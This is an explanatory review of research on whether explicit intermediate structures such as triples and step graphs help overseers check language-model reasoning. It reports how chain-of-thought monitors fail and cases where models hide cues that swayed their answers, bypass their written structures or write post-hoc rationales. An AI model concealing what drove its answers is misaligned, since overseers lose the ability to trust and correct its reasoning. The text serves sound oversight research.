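# Explicit intermediate knowledge structures as an aid to overseeing model reasoning

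## What is an explicit intermediate structure, and what is it meant to give an overseer?

An explicit intermediate structure is a set of labelled parts, such as facts, sources or calculation steps, that a language model must write down between receiving a question and answering it. Without this requirement, a model that reasons in writing uses ordinary prose. Overseers read both kinds of text for clues to how the model reached its answer, and structures appeal to them because a few labelled parts look easier to check than pages of prose. How useful the check is depends on how the model uses what it writes.

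### Tokens, chain-of-thought and reasoning models

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the model runs a large computation over all the text so far, adds the token it has picked, and runs the computation again. Quite a lot can happen in a single round. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked a Claude model for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They found internal activity that represented "Dallas is in Texas", which fed into activity that represented "the capital of Texas is Austin". When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the output changed from Austin to Sacramento. So the model had reasoned in two steps without writing either of them down.

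Chain-of-thought is text that a model writes on the way to an answer. It began as a prompting technique. Users asked models to think step by step, and the answers improved. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains the gain by comparing the text to working memory. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves in one direction through a stack of layers, and it can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the text already written. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through that text. A reasoning model is one trained to write such text at length before it answers, usually by rewarding correct final answers without grading the reasoning.

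The result can be long. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) counted the steps in small Qwen3 models' responses to mathematics problems. They found dozens to more than a hundred steps per response with the reasoning mode off, and hundreds to more than a thousand with it on.

Free chain-of-thought is reasoning written in ordinary prose, with no required form. A committed structure is a set of labelled parts that the model must write before it answers, and "committed" refers only to this order.

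### One question in four forms

Take an invented passage of four sentences:

1. Ilse Varga founded Marlow Instruments in 1961.
2. Varga was born in Szeged.
3. Szeged is a city in southern Hungary.
4. Marlow Instruments has its head office in Vienna.

The question is: in which country was Ilse Varga, the founder of Marlow Instruments, born? This is a two-hop question, since the answer takes two links, from Varga to Szeged and from Szeged to Hungary. Szeged is the bridge entity, the thing that joins the two links and appears in neither the question nor the answer. A model could commit to any of these structures before it answers "Hungary":

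| Kind | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Set of triples | (Ilse Varga, born in, Szeged); (Szeged, located in, Hungary) |
| Evidence list | Sentence 2 for the birthplace; sentence 3 for its country |
| Checklist | Does the passage give Varga's birthplace? Yes, Szeged. Does it give the country of that place? Yes, Hungary. Does any sentence give a different birthplace? No. |
| Graph of steps | a = Ilse Varga; b = birthplace of a = Szeged; c = country of b = Hungary; answer = c |

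A triple is one fact written as entity, relation, entity. Researchers were asking for triples along with answers before reasoning models existed. Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019), in *R4C*, wanted to catch reading-comprehension systems that used shortcuts, such as picking any person's name when a question began with "Who". They had crowd workers write short derivations in triple form for 4,588 questions, so that researchers could score a system's reasons as well as its answers. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, did the same on a larger scale, taking the triples for about 192,000 questions from the database Wikidata.

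Triples can record a line of reasoning or map a whole source. Those in the table record a line of reasoning, so a good set leaves out facts the reasoning doesn't use. For example, (Ilse Varga, founded, Marlow Instruments) is true and in the passage, but it isn't needed to reach the answer, Hungary. By contrast, the extraction prompt in *SAFE* (2026), a framework for verifying multi-hop answers, instructs a model to extract every factual triple from a passage. In *Reasoning with Graphs*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2025) also have the model turn the problem text into a list of triples, then answer from both the list and the text. A map of the source is not a substitute for a record of the reasoning. When Inoue and colleagues ran a program that extracted every relation from the relevant sentences, its output recovered about half of the reference steps, but its precision was only 11%.

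An evidence list takes less work to write but is less precise. Inoue and colleagues give the example of a sentence that contains two facts, that a record is an album by a certain band and that the band plays rock. Only the second matters to the question, and a pointer to the sentence doesn't show which fact is needed.

Checklists suit judgements more than look-ups. In one task in *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), a model grades chemistry answers by filling in a rubric of six to eight weighted true-or-false items, and the mark is then calculated by addition.

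In a graph of steps, each part also records which earlier parts it depends on. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) train models to write graphs for arithmetic problems. Every node has an identifier and a type. A constant node holds a value, and an operation node names an operation and lists its input nodes. An evidence graph is a related structure whose nodes are facts or claims and whose edges show which of them support others. *VeriGraph* (2026), a system for data-analysis agents, has nodes for data and nodes for claims written in plain language. It uses different types of edges for a dataset computed from another, a claim grounded in data, and a claim derived from other claims.

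### What an overseer hopes to gain

The simplest hope is that an overseer can check the parts one at a time. A reader can compare (Ilse Varga, born in, Szeged) with sentence 2 without following the rest of the argument. Inoue and colleagues asked two outside experts whether each of 50 derivation steps followed from its source sentence, and both agreed that 48 did. People had written those steps, so the result is evidence that single steps can be checked, but not that models write good ones.

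Gaps should also be easier to see. If a model wrote only the Szeged triple and answered "Hungary", the missing link would be obvious, whereas a reader can overlook it in a fluent paragraph. Han and colleagues work through a family puzzle in which Alice has three sisters and her father's brother has five nephews and nieces. Once the model draws the family as a graph, Alice and her sisters account for four of the five, which leaves an unnamed cousin who matters to the answer.

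An explicit structure is also meant to give the overseer control. According to Somov and colleagues, in what practitioners call schema-guided reasoning, a doctor who corrects one item on a diagnostic checklist, or a teacher who adjusts one rubric score, expects the final decision to change to match. Suppose an overseer finds a birth certificate from Linz. She replaces the two triples with (Ilse Varga, born in, Linz) and (Linz, located in, Austria), and she expects the model to answer "Austria". If the answer follows such edits, the structure is a mediator, meaning that the input affects the answer through it. The only way to find out is to edit the structure in an experiment and see whether the answer changes to match.

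Finally, software can do some of the checking. It can confirm that every node mentioned in a graph exists, that no required field is missing, and that an unbroken path runs from the question to the answer. *VeriGraph* defines auditing as tracing the final claims back along the edges to the raw data. Senatorov and colleagues go further and have an ordinary program, called an executor here, compute the answer from the graph by fixed rules. These checks work best on form. A program can confirm that the Varga chain is connected, but it needs a source to check whether Szeged is in Hungary.

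### Readable, correct, used

Three claims about a structure are easy to confuse: that people can read it, that it is correct, and that the model used it.

Readability is the least demanding. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores the legibility of reasoning from 0 to 4, and confused or mistaken reasoning can still get full marks if a person can follow it. *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?* (2026) gives an example of readable but mistaken reasoning. Asked which league the footballer Luka Modric plays in, a small model might answer "La Liga" and offer the triples (Modric, plays for, AC Milan) and (AC Milan, competes in, La Liga). Both triples are easy to read, but the second is false because AC Milan plays in Serie A.

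Correctness means that each part is true, or at least supported by the source, and that the answer follows from the parts. An overseer with a source and some care can check this without knowing anything about the model.

A correct account of how to reach an answer may not describe the computation the model used. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, they found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is readable and gives the right sum but is not what the researchers found the model doing.

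Even when a model's written reasoning does affect its answer, reading it is a poor guide to which sentences matter. Du and colleagues examined two sentences from one model's attempt at a geometry problem, each raising the possibility of a mistake. They restarted the model repeatedly from points before and after each sentence and recorded how often it reached its original answer. A general remark about checking the problem setup made no difference, but a remark about the coordinates of point A raised the rate from about 52% to about 94%.

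A wrong structure that the model uses is more helpful to an overseer than a true one that it ignores. Suppose the model writes (Ilse Varga, born in, Vienna) and (Vienna, located in, Austria), and answers "Austria" because of them. If the answer is wrong, the overseer can find and correct the false triple and expect the answer to improve. If the model had instead ignored a true structure, the overseer would have approved every triple and learned nothing about where the answer came from.

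### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Faithfulness is hard to measure directly because, as Emmons and colleagues point out, nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. This is one reason they turned to monitorability instead.

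Monitorability is how well a reader, human or machine, can detect some property of a model's behaviour from what it wrote. It depends on the reader and the property. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines it as detection that beats a simple baseline on cases the monitor has not seen.

Reasoning can be honest and still be hard to monitor. Li and colleagues describe two examples, both with free chain-of-thought, in which there was evidence of one property without the other. In one, a model judged whether pieces of code had security flaws, and a pattern in its internal activity tracked the step where it identified a flaw. Removing that pattern changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random patterns, which is modest evidence that the stated step influenced the answer. But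 a jury of three language models, given the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, graded the analyses correctly 42% of the time. Giving every analysis the most common grade would have been right 53% of the time. The jury accepted one analysis that confidently described a buffer overflow that could not have happened.

Their other case is the opposite. A prompt told the model that an expert favoured a wrong option, and a monitor then had to say whether the model had been swayed. The monitor was right all 22 times. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the monitor's success doesn't show whether the reasoning text reflected the model's computation.

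Structures have the same problem. A faithful graph may be too technical for the person reading it. And a checker can catch a wrong answer by noticing that the triple (Ilse Varga, born in, Vienna) contradicts sentence 2, even if the model got "Austria" from the sentence about the head office and never used the triple.

### How a structure can mislead

Bypass is when a model reaches its answer without using the structure it wrote. Varga is a common Hungarian surname, so a model could settle on Hungary from the name alone. It might still copy two true triples from the passage, and both would pass every check. Ho and colleagues tried to prevent one form of bypass when they built their questions. They required that the paragraph introducing the bridge entity not contain the final answer, because otherwise a system could skip a hop.

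A post-hoc structure is one whose content was chosen to fit an answer already settled. Suppose the model settles on Austria because the head office is in Vienna, then writes that Varga was born in Vienna because the answer needs that triple. This order can also be open and deliberate, as in *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?*, where the small model answers first, writes triples to explain that answer, and then uses them as search terms to look for evidence and reconsider. A committed structure prevents the model from writing its answer first, but the model may still have settled on one internally before writing the first triple, and the written output would look the same.

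Omission is harder to spot, because everything written down may be true and the model may have used all of it. Suppose the passage had a fifth sentence saying that a parish register gives Varga's birthplace as Linz. The model could weigh the two accounts, prefer Szeged, and write the same two triples as before. Emmons and colleagues use the term "coverage" for whether reasoning contains all the steps a person would need to reach the model's answer. The two triples would score well on coverage, since anyone can infer Hungary from them, but they wouldn't show that the model had chosen between two birthplaces.

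## How well does free chain-of-thought already serve an overseer?

Overseers already have free chain-of-thought, so a committed structure is worth adding only if it improves on that. Models often leave out things that influenced their answers, and the monitors that read the reasoning make many mistakes. But when a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, the text can reveal a lot about that reasoning.

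### Hidden cues and damaged reasoning

Two papers from 2023 set the pattern for many later tests. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues planted cues in prompts, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the right answer was always option A. The cues pulled models towards particular answers, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then had the model answer from the altered version. The answer often stayed the same, which suggested that the model hadn't needed the missing or altered part.

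Cues still sway newer reasoning models. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested six open models with eight kinds of cue. The share of answers that switched to the cued option fell only from about 27% to 20% as models got larger. They also had a second model monitor the reasoning, and found that it did not always flag a model that admitted using a cue. In one example, a model openly relied on misleading metadata and the monitor judged this reasonable. False alarms were the bigger problem. In an estimated 54.7% of cases, Qwen3-14B resisted the cue and the monitor flagged it anyway. This figure is rough because Yang and colleagues got it by multiplying two overall rates.

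### Deleting one sentence at a time

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 16 models on up to six tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews, arithmetic word problems and medical questions. They asked each model to think step by step, and they split its response into sentences. Then they deleted one sentence at a time, gave the model the question and the remaining sentences, and checked whether its answer changed. They call the share of deletions that change the answer "necessity". They also gave the model the question with only one sentence at a time, and they call the share of sentences that recover the original answer "sufficiency".

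Necessity varied enormously, both between models and between tasks:

| Model | Necessity, sentiment | Necessity, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

Deleting a sentence from Claude Opus's reasoning on 486 medical questions changed its answer less than 2% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning "genuine" when it raises accuracy and contains sentences that matter, "scaffolding" when it raises accuracy but no particular sentence matters, and "decorative" when it neither raises accuracy nor contains sentences that matter.

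A low score is weaker evidence than the word "decorative" implies. It shows that the model could manage without a step, but not whether it used that step the first time. Given a review that complained that a film was "very, very slow", GPT-5.4 wrote five steps that all pointed to a negative verdict, so deleting any one of them left four others. Basu and Chakraborty reply that redundancy can't explain a score as low as 0.1%. They argue that if a model had several independent routes to its answer, deleting a step would break at most one of them, so a score of 0.1% would imply at least a thousand routes to a yes-or-no verdict. But this counts only routes that run through the written steps. The review stays in the prompt, and the model can answer from it whichever step is deleted.

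A different problem with the high necessity scores is that scoring errors may have inflated them. When o4-mini saw the review and a single step, it recovered its original sentiment verdict only 1.6% of the time, though guessing between the two possible verdicts would match about half the time. The scoring program probably couldn't find an answer in many of the replies and counted them as changed answers. Fixing how the program read answers on a news-sorting task had already cut Claude Opus's necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Kimi's score of 3% on sentiment when asked to answer without reasoning may have the same cause. Basu and Chakraborty take this score as proof that Kimi can't do the task without written steps, but a model that always replied "positive" would do far better. The low necessity scores are more reliable, since unreadable replies would raise necessity.

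Two smaller experiments bear more directly on structures. The first used reviews written with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, and necessity rose from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus and from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2. So the same model can rely more on its written steps when it has conflicting evidence to weigh. The second asked for more explanation, which had much less effect. When told to justify why each step was necessary, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote about 18 steps instead of 12, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

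### Four properties of reasoning text

Even a good necessity score wouldn't show that a monitor can use the text. Li and colleagues add visibility and localizability to faithfulness and monitorability, and argue that each of the four needs its own evidence. Visibility means that the overseer can access the reasoning. Localizability means that researchers can find a compact part of the model that they can alter to change the behaviour predictably.

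In one study of code with possible security flaws, a jury of language models was mostly too lenient. Across three models, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. When the researchers required quotations from the code to support each point, the jury accepted almost nothing. Two human experts agreed with each other moderately well, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while the jury's agreement with either expert was about 0.15. The problem here was how the jury assessed the analyses, and more faithful reasoning wouldn't have fixed it.

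In the other study, a prompt attributed a wrong answer to an expert. Of the reasoning the researchers selected, 73% mentioned the expert, a higher rate than the 2023 work would lead one to expect. To find where in the model the cue acted, they copied internal activity from a run without the cue into a run with it and checked whether the original answer came back. In seven variations of this test, they found no site where copying restored the answer more in cases the cue had swayed than in comparison cases. This doesn't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful or that no such site exists, but it does mean that a monitor scored perfectly on these cases without any understanding of how the cue worked.

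### Checking the argument or checking the answer

Researchers who test monitors often give them the correct answer to the question. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026, *The Answer Is Not the Argument*) measured how much this inflates the results. They collected 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 very hard physics questions and determined whether each final answer was right and where the first false step was. Eight monitors then judged whether each solution contained an error.

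Without the correct answer, the monitors scored 0.637 on average. The score averages the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed, so guessing gives 0.5. With the correct answer, their average rose to 0.796, but a rule that only compared each solution's final answer with the correct one, without reading the reasoning, would have scored 0.888. On solutions with wrong answers, which such a rule can catch, the share of errors the monitors caught rose by 30 percentage points. There was no evidence of improvement on solutions that reached the right answer through a false step.

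Then the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and changed only the reference answer, using seven of the monitors:

- For 82 flawed solutions, they presented the solution's own wrong answer as the known correct one. Flagging fell by 66 percentage points compared with the true reference, and ended up 39 points below the rate with no reference at all.
- For 50 sound solutions, they presented a wrong answer as the known correct one. Flagging rose by 58 points, and 83% of the new flags blamed a step in the middle of the argument.

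The first swap even led monitors to pass solutions whose errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a monitor working without a reference had named the exact first false step. Monitors passed only 2 of those solutions when shown the true answer, but 98 when shown the matching wrong answer. Stronger monitors were affected too. The flag rate of Claude Fable 5, the best of the group, dropped from 83% with no reference to 19% with the matching wrong answer.

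The prompt stated that the reference was correct, so it was reasonable for the monitors to trust it. There were also only 24 solutions with right answers and false steps, and the error undermined the main argument in only two of them. But reference answers can be faulty even when nobody has planted an error. Yeadon and colleagues judged 16 of the 99 reference answers they reviewed closely to be wrong or physically defective.

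An overseer of a deployed model usually has no reference answer, so a structure needs to improve on the results monitors get without one. Without a reference answer, Fable 5 flagged 73% of flawed solutions and passed 96% of sound ones. Locating the error was harder, and the eight monitors identified the exact first false step in only 26% of flawed solutions on average. If a trial of structures gives the checker a reference answer, it will be just as hard to tell whether the checker read the argument better or only compared answers.

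### When a task can't be done without writing

Reasoning text can be informative without being a full record. The argument for relying on it starts from Korbak and colleagues' point about working memory, which is that a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argued that the well-known failures came from questions easy enough for the model to settle before it wrote anything. They expect a monitor to be able to follow the written steps when those steps are necessary.

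OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, gives evidence that free chain-of-thought helps an overseer. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors limited to the model's actions and final outputs, and they generally improved as the reasoning got longer. When a task required written reasoning, Astra didn't seem able to hide it.

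Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning may omit something that influenced the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that diagnoses a patient. The model may have to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, and then take the patient's age into account in a single internal computation. The diagnosis depends on the written reasoning, but the reasoning needn't mention age.

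To see how often this happens, they compared how frequently a model reached the correct diagnosis with and without a given attribute in the prompt. Call these rates p₁ and p₀. The minimum share of correct answers that the attribute must have influenced is

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If a model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't, then sex influenced at least a fifth of its correct answers, assuming it could still have reached the other four-fifths without that information. A monitorable chain-of-thought should mention sex as an influence at least that often. To exclude answers the model had settled on before reasoning, the analysis included only cases where it had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without reasoning. Sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers in these cases and a clinical attribute at least 24%, but the reasoning almost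 never mentioned either as an influence.

The method estimates rates over many responses and can't identify which ones the attribute swayed. The results also come from benign tasks and from models in the open Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. Bürger and colleagues suspect that a monitor would succeed if the model had to spend many consecutive steps on the attribute, which would fit OpenAI's result. A subtle bias can go unnoticed in necessary reasoning more easily than a long calculation can.

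Fewer tasks now require written reasoning, too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that without written steps Astra could solve mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It cautioned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI reports that Astra's chain-of-thought is substantially less monitorable than its predecessors', mostly because it is shorter and more often empty or nearly so. Much of the gap disappears when chains-of-thought of equal length are compared. The gap remained on one set of health questions, where a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers but the reasoning gave a rationale that seemed independent of the change.

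### What overseers get to see

Most of this research depends on access to raw reasoning, which outsiders often lack. They may instead get a summary prepared by the provider. According to Li and colleagues, a summary can drop the hesitation and backtracking that a monitor needs and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Summaries can also be missing, as up to 80% were when the UK AI Security Institute ran Astra through long simulated cyberattacks.

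Developers have reasons to withhold raw chain-of-thought. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, note that competitors could train models on it, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders instead of the public. Several developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR, a non-profit evaluator, under agreed terms. But when Davies and Bearman audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, they rated all three as only partly meeting their standard for outside access.

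Some experimental models reason in internal states that never become words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares monitors on such models, using hints planted in the prompt. Training monitors on a translation of the internal states into text made up for the missing written reasoning on mathematics problems, but not on question answering.

A committed structure avoids part of this problem. If a user asks for a list of triples, the triples appear in the response, where anyone who sees the answer can read them. The model may still have done lengthy hidden reasoning first, in which case the overseer is reading a write-up of finished work.

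## How is a model made to commit to a structure before it answers?

Most methods split the task into separate prompts. The model writes the structure in response to one prompt and gives its answer in response to a later one, with the structure in its context.

### Building the Varga graph

The first step is to choose a schema, a list of the kinds of entity and relation that the model may use. For the Varga passage, a workable schema has people, companies, cities and countries, joined by relations such as "founded", "born in" and "located in". Without a schema, the model might write (Ilse Varga, associated with, Szeged), which leaves open whether she was born there or only lived there. Fixing the relations in advance limits this problem, according to the survey *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2026). The survey also describes programs that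 remove duplicates and enforce the schema. But a model can still pick the wrong relation from the list. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model that linked Mozart to Salzburg by "notable work" instead of "place of birth".

Next, the model extracts the entities. If it misses Szeged, nothing connects Varga to Hungary. It can also mistake "Ilse Varga" in sentence 1 and "Varga" in sentence 2 for two different people. The founder and the woman from Szeged are then in separate parts of the graph, with no path from the question to the answer. *Less is More* (2025) includes a proof that a graph gives a retrieval system no advantage over plain text unless the system merges different names for the same thing.

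Extracting relations can go wrong in more ways. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, compared triples from several models with the source sentences and found similar kinds of error in all of them. From a sentence saying that Karl Marx was born in Trier and studied in Bonn, a model might produce (Trier, related to, Bonn), a link the sentence doesn't state. A model might also turn a report that found no link between a drug and strokes into a triple asserting one. Sometimes a model keeps the main fact but drops a date or place. Losing "1961" from sentence 1 wouldn't affect a question about Varga's birthplace, but it would affect one about when she founded the company.

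Strong models make few such errors in what they write. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), 2.4% of 6,014 extracted triples were faulty. But that figure excludes facts the model failed to extract, and a missing fact can break a chain just as a false one can. In *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* (2026), small models recovered about 71% of the true facts in each story about family relationships. If each fact independently had a 71% chance of entering the graph, a two-link chain would be complete about half the time and a four-link chain about a quarter of the time.

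The fourth step is to check for gaps. If the graph doesn't yet show where Szeged is, the model can return to sentence 3 for the missing fact. It could also supply the fact from memory, and unless the schema required a sentence number for each triple, the result would look exactly like a triple taken from the passage. A complete path can also contain a false fact. In *Less but Sufficient* (2026), researchers planted false facts in graphs from three datasets. Checks that used only the graph failed to catch a wrong answer on 41% to 98% of the affected questions, depending on the dataset.

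Finally, the model answers from the result.

### Three strengths of commitment

Methods differ in how much that last step depends on the structure. The weakest form of commitment is to prompt the model for triples and rely on it to follow the instructions and write them properly. In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction*, about 1% of replies contained no valid data in the required format, even after a retry.

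In a stronger form, software enforces a schema as the model writes by blocking any token that would break it. Every graph then has the right fields in the right places, but its triples can still be false.

With both of these, the model usually still has the original input when it answers, so it can reread the passage or rely on Varga's surname, regardless of what its triples contain. Removing the passage would prevent rereading, but the model could still use its memory and the surname, which is in the question.

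In the strongest form of commitment, a program computes the answer from the structure, as in the arithmetic graphs of Senatorov and colleagues. Changing a triple that the calculation uses can then change the answer, regardless of what the model would have output.

### Reasoning with Graphs

Han and colleagues use only prompts. They first prompt the model to write a graph of the problem. They then prompt it to check whether the graph meets the requirements and, if it doesn't, to write a new version. They repeat this check for up to five rounds, then prompt the model to answer based on the latest graph and the original context.

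Han and colleagues tested this on logic puzzles and multi-hop questions. These are the scores for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Task | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIW (simple family puzzles) | 6.6% | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| AIW+ (harder family puzzles) | 11.8% | 23.5% | 52.9% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 57.0% | 54.8% | 63.4% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission puzzles) | 36.1% | 35.7% | 40.4% |
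| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 72.2% | 72.9% | 77.4% |
| MuSiQue (multi-hop) | 61.3% | 60.6% | 71.9% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (multi-hop) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 90.4% |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 54.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The largest gain comes from very few questions. GPT-4o's AIW+ scores are all multiples of one-seventeenth, so it probably improved from 4 right answers to 9. The loop also gives the model several passes at a problem, while ordinary chain-of-thought gives it one. But the extra passes don't seem to explain all of the improvement. On LogiQA, sampling several chains-of-thought and taking the most common answer scored 58.1%, about five points below the graph method. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model tested, got none of the family puzzles right with a graph.

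Han and colleagues think the loop helps by making the model look for things the problem leaves unstated. To test this, they added the missing relatives to the AIW+ puzzles. GPT-4o's score with chain-of-thought rose from 23.5% to 94.1%, so finding those relatives had been most of the difficulty.

The model checks its own graph, but it missed mistakes in some of the published graphs. In the puzzle about Alice's cousins, the final graph attaches the missing niece or nephew to the wife of Alice's uncle. It shows no sibling of Alice's father who could be the child's parent. The model's count of five cousins is right, but the graph doesn't show why this child is one of them.

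Another question asks for a city's population rank within the country that won a rugby tournament in Las Vegas. The final graph lists Bermuda as the winner, but it ranks Jacksonville, Florida, among cities in the United States. The model answered "12th", the American ranking. An overseer who read the triples would see that this answer doesn't follow from them, so the graph helps find the mistake even though it didn't prevent it.

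### Graphs built from memory and search

Han and colleagues start from a text that contains the facts. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction*, start from the question alone. Their method has four stages:

1. The model turns the question into a few starting triples.
2. It chooses entities that need more detail and adds facts about them from memory, up to three links out.
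3. It picks one triple at a time to correct or extend, using results from Wikipedia and Google, for up to five rounds.
4. It looks for the answer in the finished graph.

With Llama 4 Scout, the graph built from memory did slightly better than chain-of-thought. The score rose from 64.4% to 68.1% on ComplexWebQuestions, from 45.3% to 48.3% on HotpotQA and from 11.7% to 14.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for language models. Adding search made little difference on ComplexWebQuestions but raised the score to 54.8% on HotpotQA and 37.1% on SimpleQA. Search also helps without a graph, so a fairer comparison is with a baseline that retrieved plain text, which scored 48.3% on HotpotQA and 16.6% on SimpleQA. This comparison isn't exact either, because the baseline used only Wikipedia.

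Wu and colleagues also measured how often the finished graph contained the correct answer. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of questions the model answered correctly, and the second is the share of correct answers found in the graphs, both with search:

| Model | ComplexWebQuestions | HotpotQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% / 66.0% | 67.6% / 53.9% | 43.3% / 48.1% |
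| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% / 67.8% | 68.2% / 58.5% | 23.5% / 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 65.4% / 53.2% | 47.8% / 41.7% | 21.3% / 37.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.7% / 61.5% | 54.8% / 48.6% | 37.1% / 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.8% / 71.0% | 64.8% / 54.2% | 35.4% / 47.0% |

On the first two sets, every model answered correctly more often than its graph contained the answer. Taken at face value, the HotpotQA figures for GPT-4o mean that at least a fifth of its correct answers weren't in the graph it had built. Wu and colleagues suggest that models fall back on memorised knowledge. If so, they would be bypassing the graph, and an overseer reading it would find nothing to support the answer.

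The scoring may explain part of the gap. A language model judged the answers and was told to accept partial ones, and a graph can support the answer to a yes-or-no question without containing the word "yes". Under exact matching, GPT-4o's HotpotQA score falls to 45.0%, below the share of answers found in its graphs. But exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so the lower score doesn't rule out that the model bypassed its graphs.

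A more direct test supports the memory explanation. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) gave six recent models a graph unrelated to the question and scored their answers from 0 to 1 by how many words they shared with the correct one. The models averaged 0.231 when allowed to use their own knowledge and 0.005 when told to use only the supplied facts. The prompts also asked for different answer formats, which may account for some of the difference, but the models could clearly answer some questions without the graph. The final prompt in Wu and colleagues' method tells the model to find the answer in the graph, but also describes the graph as "for your reference".

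The SimpleQA results show the opposite problem. Gemini's graphs contained the answer to 49.4% of questions, but the model answered only 23.5% correctly. On at least a quarter of the questions, it apparently wrote down the right answer and then gave a different one.

### Auditing beliefs before acting

An agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions, can do more damage with a false belief because it may store the belief and act on it later. In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) have the agent record candidate beliefs and audit them before it commits to one. Each candidate consists of a claim and the steps that led to it. The agent writes four candidates, using prompts that encourage different styles of reasoning, and selects two to audit. The audit labels each problem with its step number and one of six types, which include missing assumptions, circular reasoning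 and unjustified inferences. It also provides a test that the corrected step must pass. The agent rewrites only the faulty steps and repeats the audit for up to ten rounds.

On the Varga question, one candidate might infer from her Hungarian surname that she was probably born in Hungary. The audit would flag the inference as unjustified and require a sentence that gives her birthplace. The agent could then cite sentences 2 and 3 and keep the answer it got from the surname.

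Yuan and colleagues compared the method with chain-of-thought on six question-answering datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 3.5 to 5.4 percentage points. Most of the improvement probably comes from having several candidate answers. On HotpotQA, generating two answers and selecting one scored 42.9%, against 38.3% for chain-of-thought. The audit doesn't seem to be the reason, since the full method scored 43.7% on the same dataset and a version without the audit scored 43.8%.

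The audit reduced the number of problems found in the reasoning. On HotpotQA, chain-of-thought averaged 1.98 problems per response, compared with 1.37 for the method without its audit and 0.37 for the full method. Yuan and colleagues present this as an improvement in faithfulness, but they measured whether the evidence supports each step, not whether the step produced the answer. They also used the same audit to guide the repairs and to score the results, which favours a method that keeps revising until its own audit passes.

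### Enforcing a schema before a causal judgement

In *Structured Thinking Matters*, Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025) use software to enforce the structure. They tell the model which variables are correlated and which are independent, then ask whether a causal claim follows. The model first writes a graph in JSON, a standard data format, with a numbered node for each variable and a labelled edge for each relationship. It then receives the graph along with its original instructions and answers yes or no.

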